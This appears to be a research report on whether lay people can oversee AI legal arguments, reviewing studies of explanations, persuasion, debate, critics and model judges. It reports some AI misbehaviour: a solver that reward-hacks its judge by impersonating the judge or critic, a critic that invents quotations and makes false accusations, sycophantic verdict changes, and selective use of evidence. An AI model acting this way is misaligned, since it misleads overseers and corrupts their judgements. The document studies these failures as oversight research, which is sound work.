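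A larger experiment found that explanations made people rely more on the AI without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw some facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. Most also read an explanation GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of their 20 predictions, participants learned whether they were right.

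People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when they saw the prediction alone. No other style of explanation made a statistically reliable difference. In an unplanned analysis, much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which may be why accuracy did not improve. Extremely persuasive explanations produced no more agreement than neutral ones, and people took longer to decide after reading them. Perhaps the pushy language put them off. An overseer who watches only for such language would miss the neutral explanations, which had the clearest effect.

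### Looking things up

The obvious advice to the tenant is to research the argument before accepting it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this advice with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions. Half of the questions were about contract or evidence law and came from a bar exam guide, changed so that people couldn't find the answers by searching for the wording. The others were about surgery and Lojban. Few participants had any legal training.

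For each question, participants said how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's step-by-step argument for one answer, and gave new probabilities. They then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI and gave final probabilities. They knew that the AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

The participants' final answers were right about 74% of the time, as often as if they had accepted every AI answer without reading it. Research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Offering some participants $15 for each correct answer did not remove the effect.

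The AI got twelve questions wrong, and if people weigh evidence well, research should on average make them *less* confident in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. They suggest that when participants found support for any of the AI's claims, they became surer of its conclusion. Alternatively, the online material on those twelve questions may be misleading, in which case a fair-minded researcher might have reached the wrong answer too.

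Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. The prompt had told the model to include anything important that the answer had overlooked. The questions didn't help, and participants who had them got 73% right. Experts reviewed the questions for the twelve wrong answers and thought about 40% would send a non-expert in a useful direction, including 14 of the 36 questions for the six wrong answers about law. So a tenant who asks the AI what to check in its argument may get some useful leads, but would probably waste time on others.

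Recchia and colleagues also had ten people research the questions without seeing an AI answer. They got 73% right on average, but their scores varied much more than those in the main experiment. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have moved the scores of both good and bad researchers closer to the AI's accuracy, but ten people are too few to be sure.

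Questioning the AI directly did not work much better. In another experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, including one on contract law and one on evidence law. They answered 71% correctly, compared with 75% for the model alone. One of each person's questions was one the model had previously answered wrongly, and 72 of the 192 people got that question right. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Catching contradictions is useful, but it won't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

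These results conflict with an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that people did worse on factual questions when they sent the model more than one message. People may have talked longer about harder questions, though, so the conversations may not have caused the worse results. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. This works well for someone who knows part of the subject, but a non-expert judging a legal argument has little knowledge to contribute.

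In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that their negative results apply only to the simple methods they tried. Better ways of helping an overseer may still work.

### When the evidence is on the same page

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found less to worry about. In the study, 208 people each assessed eight factual claims, such as the claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI gave a verdict on each claim and a percentage for its certainty, and half of its verdicts were wrong. One group saw nothing more, another also read an explanation of the verdict based on the evidence, and a third instead read an explanation of what in the evidence made the AI more or less certain. Everyone could stay on the page and open the two documents the AI had used. They then decided whether to use the AI's verdict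 or do more research.

| What participants read | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically reliable. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations based on extracts from the evidence need not make people rely too much on AI.

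An argument for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points in both experiments, so the contrast with the exam problems is smaller than it seems. The experiments differed much more in how well people told right answers from wrong ones. In all three of Warren and colleagues' groups, people used right verdicts 37 to 39 points more often than wrong ones, nearly twice the largest gap on the exam problems. This is most likely because they could compare the verdict with something other than the AI's own argument. About two thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people followed links to sources only 22% to 28% of the time, so putting the documents on the same page probably helped.

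But access to evidence can't be the whole explanation, because Recchia and colleagues' participants could use the internet and still became more confident in wrong answers. They had to work out what to look for and whether what they found was relevant. Warren and colleagues' participants had two relevant documents in ordinary language, and a wrong verdict could contradict what they had just read.

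The experiments differ in other ways too. Choosing to "do more research" carried no penalty and let a cautious person avoid committing, whereas people judging the exam problems had to call each answer right or wrong. The AI's stated certainty may also have made people less willing to accept some verdicts. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them.

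People given explanations were also less likely to open all the documents. In the groups with explanations, 55% and 57% did so, compared with 83% of people without one. This did no obvious harm here, but a reader who stops at the AI's extract will miss whatever it leaves out. Warren and colleagues warn that an AI could mislead people by picking evidence selectively, especially from long or complex documents.

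### Legal advice from a lawyer or an AI

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) came closer than any of these experiments to testing whether people would act on an argument about their own legal problem. It reports three experiments with 288 lay people in the UK. The researchers took 18 problems in traffic, planning and property law, inspired by questions on Reddit, and had both ChatGPT and specialist lawyers write a short answer to each. Participants read half of the problems with ChatGPT's advice and half with a lawyer's, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice.

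Participants who didn't know who had written the advice rated ChatGPT's at 7.23 on average and the lawyers' at 6.74. A repeat with new participants gave 7.08 and 6.82. When participants knew the source, the difference almost disappeared, with averages of 7.42 and 7.30. In the last experiment, participants did slightly better than chance at telling the two sources apart. Given one text from each, they would rank the lawyer's as more likely to be by a lawyer about 59% of the time.

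The experiments measured preference and did not test whether people could detect mistakes. Nobody checked the accuracy of the advice, so participants who preferred ChatGPT may have done so because its answers were better. In one of the problems, a homeowner says that the council has refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insists on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer wrote that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, barring exceptions such as conservation areas. Both answers cite planning legislation. A lay reader who saw both could tell that they disagree but not which one is right, and a participant would have seen only one of them.

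Schneiders and colleagues don't know why people preferred ChatGPT's advice. It averaged 124 words, compared with 170 for the lawyers' advice, but scored as harder to read. They suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. The lawyers' caution may also have counted against them. In another problem, a landlord had agreed in conversation to a tenant's dog, despite a "no pets" clause. ChatGPT wrote that this consent could change the agreement if the tenant had evidence of it. The lawyer called that a hard argument to make and warned that it could fail if the lease allowed changes only in writing. A tenant would need to know that, but it would hardly make them more confident about acting.

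### How persuasive current models are

Most of the explanations in these experiments came from models that are now old. More recently, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasive ability of AI models with that of several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did. The AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

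The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human message length and speed, it only tied with coached debaters. The AI's advantage over people was also somewhat larger among participants who knew less about the issue. In a separate test, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

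Policy positions have no agreed correct answer, so these results don't measure how often people accept false arguments. They are still worrying for an overseer, because if information is what persuades people, a long, calm argument can persuade them with claims they have no time to check.

### Which results apply to arguments about rules

The finding that research increases confidence in wrong answers should carry over best to legal arguments. Half of the questions in that experiment were about how legal rules apply to facts, although the main results combine them with questions about surgery and Lojban. The structure of legal arguments also makes the mistake easy. Suppose the tenant thinks that each of four independent steps has a 90% chance of being right. The conclusion needs all four, so it has a 66% chance of being right. If the tenant searches online and confirms beyond doubt that a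 home without heating is uninhabitable, that chance rises only to 73%. A tenant who finds good support for that step, and then for the 14 days, may feel that the whole argument is sound even though the step about written notice is as doubtful as before.

The more encouraging result from Warren and colleagues should apply when a short text is enough to settle whether a step in the argument is right. If an AI put the lease rule and the relevant passage of a court decision beside its argument, the tenant could more easily catch a misquotation or a missing element. This would help the tenant much less in deciding whether their case resembles the one in the decision, because a non-expert can't tell just by reading which differences matter in law.

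The exam problems are probably a best case for explanations, because when a model gets a physics problem wrong, its working may contain a visible mistake. If an argument about a rule leaves out an exception, nothing in the argument shows the omission. The predictions about students and incomes are an even weaker basis for generalising, since no argument could prove that a student will pass.

The preference for AI advice should also apply here, because the participants were lay people reading legal advice. If it does, non-experts may prefer a worse argument that leaves out its weak points to a sound one that admits them.

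## Whether hearing the opposing argument helps

The tenant who reads the six steps about the boiler sees only one side's argument, as does nearly everyone who asks an AI for advice. A court would let the landlord reply, and the tenant could get something similar by asking a second model to argue the landlord's side.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too complicated for people to judge directly. Two models take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One model wins only if the other loses. For the lease, a debate might go like this:

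1. Both models receive the rule, the facts and the question of whether the tenant may leave without penalty.
2. One model argues that the rule applies, and the other argues that it does not.
3. Each model reads what the other wrote and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The tenant reads the exchange, in some versions asking questions along the way, and picks a side.

Hearing the opposing argument is attractive mainly because the opponent can search the statute for the non-expert. For example, the landlord's model might cite a section, forty pages after the lease rule, that takes the right away from any tenant who has refused access for servicing in the past year. The tenant then only has to read that section and check the date of the refused visit. Similarly, the opponent can correct a misreading of "written notice" by quoting the statute's definition.

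OpenAI, where Irving and colleagues worked, described a similar benefit for reasoning too long to show a person. The two models can argue about simpler and simpler facts until they reach one the person can judge directly. Some versions of this idea have formal guarantees.

Debate relies on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. That seems plausible when the lie is a false quotation, but less so when the dispute is about whether a rule covers a case. If the landlord's model outputs the claim that courts rarely accept a text message as notice, and the tenant's model outputs the claim that they often do, the tenant has two claims to check instead of one. The opposing model may also miss an exception to the rule or invent one.

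### Hidden texts and visible ones

Early experiments mostly used questions about long reading passages. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one or two turns between people and found that the debates did not reliably help judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a text that was hidden from the judge, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit from debate with language models as debaters, and their human judges reached up to 88% accuracy.

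Debate helped less when nothing was hidden from the judge. Also in 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton found that a debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer the question without one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this pattern as a sign that some of the early gains came from giving the judge evidence rather than helping the judge check it.

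With an argument about a rule, the non-expert has only some of the evidence. The tenant can read the lease rule and knows the facts, but hasn't read the rest of the statute or the court decisions. An objection that cites an overlooked section gives the tenant new evidence, much as the debaters did in the experiments with a hidden text. An objection that missing a service can break a boiler adds less new evidence, because the tenant already has step 5 and has to decide whether it is right. The comparison with those experiments is imperfect because the debaters had read the whole passage, while a model arguing about the lease may not have found all the relevant law.

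### People judging contested claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones. Half of the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. They gave a verdict before and after reading three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, with cited sources, and could ask questions between rounds. The argument was either a debate, in which two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, or a consultancy, in which one copy argued for a single answer, which was correct in about half the cases.

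*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics that most people know little about. It reports 507 judgments, one per participant. On one topic, supersonic aircraft, a participant might have to decide whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only funded exploratory research. By design, about half the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft have never existed.

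| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues: consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues: debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Carro and colleagues: consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both experiments and consultancy did not. The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically reliable, but it probably exaggerates the benefit. The debate group began well below 50%, and people who guessed both times would have risen to about 50% without reading anything. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by about nine points, which could easily be due to chance with roughly a hundred people in each condition. The improvement on related claims was not reliable. Carro and colleagues also wrote the claims themselves and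 did not have experts verify them.

The results from Rahman and colleagues are firmer, with 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy and final scores that were reliably ten points higher with debate. Participants with mainstream views ended up 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, while the difference for sceptics was only 4.7 points, which could be chance. Much of the difference for the mainstream group came from the harm done by consultancy, where the lone advocate changed a right verdict into a wrong one in 22.9% of that group's sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate.

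### When the lone adviser is usually right

The averages for consultancy combine judges' responses to right and wrong advice. Calculated from the session counts that Rahman and colleagues report, judges' final agreement with the consultant was about 84% when it argued for the right answer and 63% when it argued for the wrong one. In the debates, where both answers were opposed, the wrong answer won only 30% of the time instead of 63%, but the right answer also won less often, 70% of the time instead of 84%.

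So debate reduces false acceptance a lot, at the price of some false rejection. Whether it produces more correct verdicts overall depends on how often the lone adviser is right. If the adviser is right a fraction p of the time, and judges behave as they did in this experiment, the share of correct verdicts under consultancy is

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

Consultancy would match debate's 70% if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. With a consultant that is right 90% of the time, about 79% of verdicts would be correct, so adding an equally skilled opponent would lower accuracy on average. People might trust such a consultant more than these judges trusted theirs, and a model that is honestly mistaken may argue differently from one that researchers have told to defend a wrong answer. Still, an experiment in which the consultant is wrong half the time makes consultancy look worse than it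 would be with a mostly reliable AI.

The tenant may still prefer debate, because moving out on a bad argument may do more harm than staying a little longer to check a good one. If so, cutting the false acceptance rate from 63% to 30% may be worth the extra false rejections. An opponent that objects only when it thinks the answer is wrong would be better, though.

### Confidence

Debate also seems to make people's confidence more informative. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be true. Lower is better, and someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25. Judges who heard a debate scored 0.231, slightly better than that, while judges who heard only one advocate (consultancy) scored 0.335, which is worse.

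When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts of people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and kept only about a quarter of the verdicts. If a debate leaves the tenant unsure, that is a fairly good reason to ask a lawyer. Feeling sure is not a very good reason to skip one, because 25% of verdicts were wrong even at the higher threshold.

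### Several judges

Carro and colleagues also reanalysed the individual verdicts as group votes. The majority verdict was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest final score of any method they tried with people. The difference between the two kinds of voting is small enough to be due to chance.

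Some gain from voting is expected. If three judges are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each judge is right with probability p = 0.61, a majority vote of three independent judges is right 66% of the time. For p = 0.4, it is right only 35% of the time, because voting also amplifies mistakes that most of the judges share. Legal terms with a misleading ordinary meaning tend to cause such mistakes. If most lay people think that a two-year stay cannot be "indefinite", adding more of them to the vote will make the wrong answer more likely to win.

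Discussing the debate after reading it did not improve accuracy. In the groups that did so, individual accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate and was 62.2% after the discussion. Discussion seems to have helped juries more, correcting some of their mistakes about the law. But Carro's participants talked for only three to ten minutes and probably had no special knowledge to share.

### Models as judges

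Models might replace the tenant as judge, or at least advise on the verdict. Carro and colleagues found that debate made some models better judges and others worse. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers already, so they had little to gain from the arguments.

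In another test, Carro and colleagues told models what to believe at the start and had them discuss the debate in panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, an outnumbered copy gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time but a wrong one only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas. It is unclear whether the improvement came from the different models or the personas. Asking several copies of the same chatbot to talk until they agree probably would not help a tenant much.

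### Non-programmers judging code

None of the human judges so far had to follow technical reasoning they were not trained to understand. Researchers at New York University tried to test this more directly by asking people who could not program which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Either one model argued for one answer or two models argued for opposite answers, and the judges could search the web. These judges were closer to the tenant's position, because they could see everything and still not know how to evaluate it.

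The experiment stopped after two pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. GPT-4 Turbo could not argue competently for wrong answers on easier problems, and Claude 3 Opus made too many mistakes on harder ones, whichever side it argued. The test was supposed to represent a skilled model misleading a non-expert, but judges did so well with a single consultant that the researchers decided it was invalid and did not count it as evidence against debate. Current models could surely argue much better, so the same design might work now.

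The judges also made little use of the search engine, visiting fewer than one website per case on average. If a tenant behaves similarly, they may not look up a decisive section of the statute even when the landlord's model cites it.

### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues replaced the opposing advocate with a *critic*, a model that examines a proposed answer and says whether and why it is wrong. The critic was free to agree. One copy of a strong model solved a problem and defended its solution, another copy criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy condition there was no critic. The advocate always defended its own answer, so the comparison avoids the artificial 50% error rate of the earlier experiments. (That matters for model judges too. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about the early research, mentions one that believed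 the lone advocate about 90% of the time.)

The problems were programming tasks and visual logic puzzles, both of which a computer can mark. The judge saw the whole problem and solution. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by *macro-F1*, which averages the F1 scores for identifying right solutions and for identifying wrong ones, so that a judge cannot do well by accepting everything. They also read the transcripts to see how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

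| Strong model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding the critic | Judges who checked: consultancy | Judges who checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
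| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings and made no reliable difference in the other two. Where it helped, it cut false acceptance by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left false rejection about the same. This is a better trade-off than in the COVID-19 debates, perhaps because a critic that is allowed to agree is less likely to attack a right answer. The gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues used a simpler prompt for the judge, so the exact size of the gains is uncertain.

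In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges checked less often when they had a critic to read. With only five pairings, and the two factors always present or absent together, nobody can tell which matters more. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones.

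In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues describe a case of each kind. In the first, a program had to build a tree, a set of points branching out from a root, so that the sizes of all its subtrees added up to a requested total. The program rejected only totals smaller than the number of points, n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs, found no problem and accepted the program. When a critic stated the true minimum and gave a failing example, the judge confirmed that the subtree sizes of a three-point tree can't add up to less than five, and rejected the program.

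In the second case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero. The objection was easy to check, but the judge didn't check it. Instead, the judge wrote that the program had a special rule for zero, which it did not, and accepted the program.

The first case is encouraging for the tenant because the judge only had to test one small claim, rather than solve the problem. An example of such a claim is "Section 41 removes this right from tenants who have refused access in the past year." The claim "A court would probably not regard a text message as sufficient" would qualify only if the critic cited a decision to that effect.

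The critic's first message produced all the measurable benefit. Judges who saw only that message agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. In the pairing where debate helped with code, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not help as much, so more computing power alone does not explain the benefit there. For a tenant, this suggests a simple procedure of getting the argument, asking a separate model once what is wrong with it, and looking up whatever it cites.

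Arcadia Alignment, a research group, found more mixed results for replies. It generated many solutions to each problem and selected those that a weak judge scored highest. On programming problems this lowered accuracy, because the selected solutions were often wrong. Letting a critic comment before the judge scored each solution prevented this drop. Adding a reply to the critic helped further on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. Selecting the most effective critiques did not measurably improve results over using ordinary ones. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so small effects would have been hard to detect.

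### Training models to debate

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train models, and an overseer might benefit from this training without ever reading a debate. Training on a judge's approval can reward convincing mistakes, but a critic might prevent this by pointing out the mistakes before the judge sets the reward. An early test of debate training, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), reports that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the models were trained to win debates.

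Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with a more capable model in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, which works like RLHF but uses a model's verdicts instead of people's. *Reward hacking* here means learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. They trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker, unchanging model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the judge also read a short critique, and the Gemini model was trained as both solver and critic. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share.

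Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, compared with peaks of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a computer marked the final answers. The two-point gain is small, but the stability matters more in a subject like law, where developers often have no answer key for judging when to stop training.

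However, the critic did not learn to be honest. It often conceded early in training but rarely later, even though it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out real gaps in the solver's reasoning, but also to quibble about ambiguous wording. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply helped that judge considerably but made no difference to the stronger one. Replies may have added nothing for Elasky and colleagues because their critics had no special training to win.

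In early trials without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe work by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's answers improved while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections.

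If a critic always objects, the fact that it objected gives the tenant no information, so an objection helps only if the tenant can check its content. The tenant can catch an invented quotation by checking the source. Quibbles about wording are harder to dismiss because some of them win real legal cases. Someone judging a mathematical argument can work out whether an ambiguity affects the answer, but a tenant can't easily tell whether a court would care about one.

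### Debates about legal rules

No published experiment appears to have asked lay people to judge AI debates about whether a rule applies to a case. Researchers have built systems with opposing legal advocates, and the survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes several simulated courtrooms, but the judge is usually another model rather than a lay person. In *Which Changes Matter?* (2026), one model looks for facts that support liability, and another looks for missing elements, exceptions and alternative readings. A logic program then decides which rules apply. The second model does what the tenant needs someone to do, but the design does not test whether the tenant could judge its work.

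*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of discussion itself. Models received one or more articles of the Japanese Civil Code and had to decide whether a statement followed from them. Three copies of a model, each playing a different expert, discussed the question and then voted or tried to agree. The copies were not assigned opposing sides, and there was no separate judge.

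One question concerned a person with restricted legal capacity who acts as legal agent for another such person. Under the article, an agent's restricted capacity is no ground for cancelling an act, except in this situation. A single model overlooked the exception in all three attempts. In the discussion, the first expert noticed it and the others agreed. Debate is meant to catch such oversights, but the first expert found the exception before reading anyone else's argument, so asking a single model again with a different prompt might have worked just as well.

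In another question, an accurate objection misled the experts. They were judging the statement that a creditor who holds land as security pays the land's management costs unless the contract provides otherwise. All three accepted it at first. In the second round, one objected that the article contained no such exception, and the other two gave in. The article does lack the exception, but the statement is correct according to the answer key, presumably because the exception comes from elsewhere in the law. A lay judge who carefully checked the objection against the article would have made the same mistake.

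Discussion helped some models and harmed others. When models tried to agree, one mid-sized model's accuracy rose from 80.9% to 88.5%, a stronger one's stayed at about 89%, and a weak one's fell from 71.9% to 64.5%. More rounds of discussion tended to reduce accuracy. Disagreement was more useful as a warning that an answer might be wrong. For mid-tier models, unanimous votes were right about 70% of the time and split votes only 48%, so a tenant who gets a split vote should treat the question as open.

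All the methods failed on the same 17% to 24% of the questions. Nguyen and colleagues examined these questions and found that most required legal knowledge that the supplied articles did not state. All the experts were copies of one model reading the same text, so none of them could supply what the others lacked. An opponent for the tenant would need to search the rest of the statute and the court decisions, and cite what it found precisely enough for the tenant to look it up.

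## How far the advocate's skill decides the outcome

Suppose the tenant asks one of the best current models to argue for leaving and an old free chatbot to argue for the landlord. The first argument is more convincing, and the tenant decides to move out. The tenant can't tell from a single debate whether the rule applies or the better model made a weak case look strong.

Courts have the same problem when one side has a better lawyer. A judge has to be open to argument, because a hearing is pointless if the judge has already decided. But if the better advocate always won, the result would depend on who could afford that advocate. A good judge therefore has to respond to good reasons without simply siding with whoever argues best. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how well models do this when they decide legal disputes.

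### Measuring persuadability

Suttle and Lillis used 15 appeals on which the court's judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each model wrote 300 arguments of up to 300 words, half for each side. GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive advocate and GPT-4o the least.

The judges were 20 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different limits on reasoning. For each trial, Suttle and Lillis drew a case at random and one argument for each side, each from a different advocate. Every judge decided the same 1,200 trials. Chance determined which advocate got which side, so if only the merits of the case mattered, each advocate would win about half the time.

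*Pairwise persuadability* measures how far the results for two advocates depart from an even split:

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of trials that each advocate won, and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, p₂ is 50/200 = 0.25. The score runs from 0, when they win equally often, to 0.5, when one of them always wins. (A judge that tossed a coin would score about 0.04 on average over 100 trials, because the formula counts a lucky lead for either advocate.)

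The judges' average scores across all pairings ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the more successful advocate in a pair won about 58% to 70% of the time. In the most unequal pairing, the more successful advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

Average accuracy can be good even when the advocates' skill has a large effect on who wins. Suppose the right side wins 70% of debates between equally skilled advocates, as it did in the COVID-19 debates, and a better advocate adds 15 percentage points to a side's chances. The right side then wins 85% of the time with the better advocate and 55% with the worse one. If each side is equally likely to get the better advocate, the average is still 70%. Rahman and colleagues had two copies of the same model argue against each other, so their results are weak evidence about debates between unequal advocates.

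A cautious tenant could always give the better model to the landlord. With the same numbers, the tenant would accept a wrong argument for leaving 15% of the time instead of 30%, but would accept a right one only 55% of the time instead of 70%. The gap between the two rates stays at 40 points, so the tenant gets no better at telling right arguments from wrong ones.

### When a low score is a bad sign

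A judge can score low on persuadability because it has a firm view of the case, or because it can't tell which argument is better. If both arguments seem equally good to a judge, the advocate's skill makes no difference to the verdict.

Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to distinguish between these explanations. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. In the other, each judge first decided a case from the facts alone and then read one argument by GPT-5.1 for the opposite conclusion. The table shows some of the results.

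| Judge | More successful advocate won, average pairing | More successful advocate won, most unequal pairing | Verdict changed when order reversed | Verdict changed by one opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 72% | 38% | 86% |
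| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5-nano was probably choosing more or less at random between arguments it could not compare, although it looks like the most independent judge in the first two columns. Reversing the order of the arguments changed more than half of its verdicts, and a single opposing argument usually changed its answer. GPT-5.1 had a similar average score but mostly kept its own answer when given only the opposing argument. The experiment does not show whether that answer was any good.

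Reversing the order in which the parties were presented changed between 11% and 58% of verdicts across all 20 judges. GPT-5-nano had the highest rate, and the next highest was 38%. Three judges reliably favoured the party presented first, and five reliably favoured the party presented second. Many of the other changes followed no consistent preference.

Some of those changes may have nothing to do with order, because models sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. Suttle and Lillis therefore compared the reversals with how consistently each judge answered when it had read no arguments. Most judges were much more consistent without arguments. However, reading two good arguments may itself make a judge less consistent, whatever their order, so repeating the original prompts would have been a better comparison.

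In another version of the single-argument test, the judges could also see their own first verdict, as they would in an ordinary chat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict 55% of the time, compared with 11% when it saw only the argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to go along with the user. So a tenant who argues with a chatbot until it changes its verdict learns little about what the lease means.

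Similar checks would be useful for people. A tenant who finds both arguments equally convincing and picks one on a hunch would also seem hard to persuade. The tenant can't easily forget the first reading, but could give a friend the two arguments in the opposite order and see whether the friend reaches the same verdict.

### Better points or better writing

A skilled advocate may win by finding a better legal point, which gives the judge something new to consider, or by expressing the same point better, which mainly makes the judge more likely to agree.

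Suttle and Lillis tested whether weak advocates lost mainly because they missed good points. For half of the advocates' written arguments, they provided a summary of the arguments from the real case, which should have helped weak advocates catch up if missed points were the main problem. Persuadability fell for 14 of the 20 judges, but the drop was not statistically reliable for any of them.

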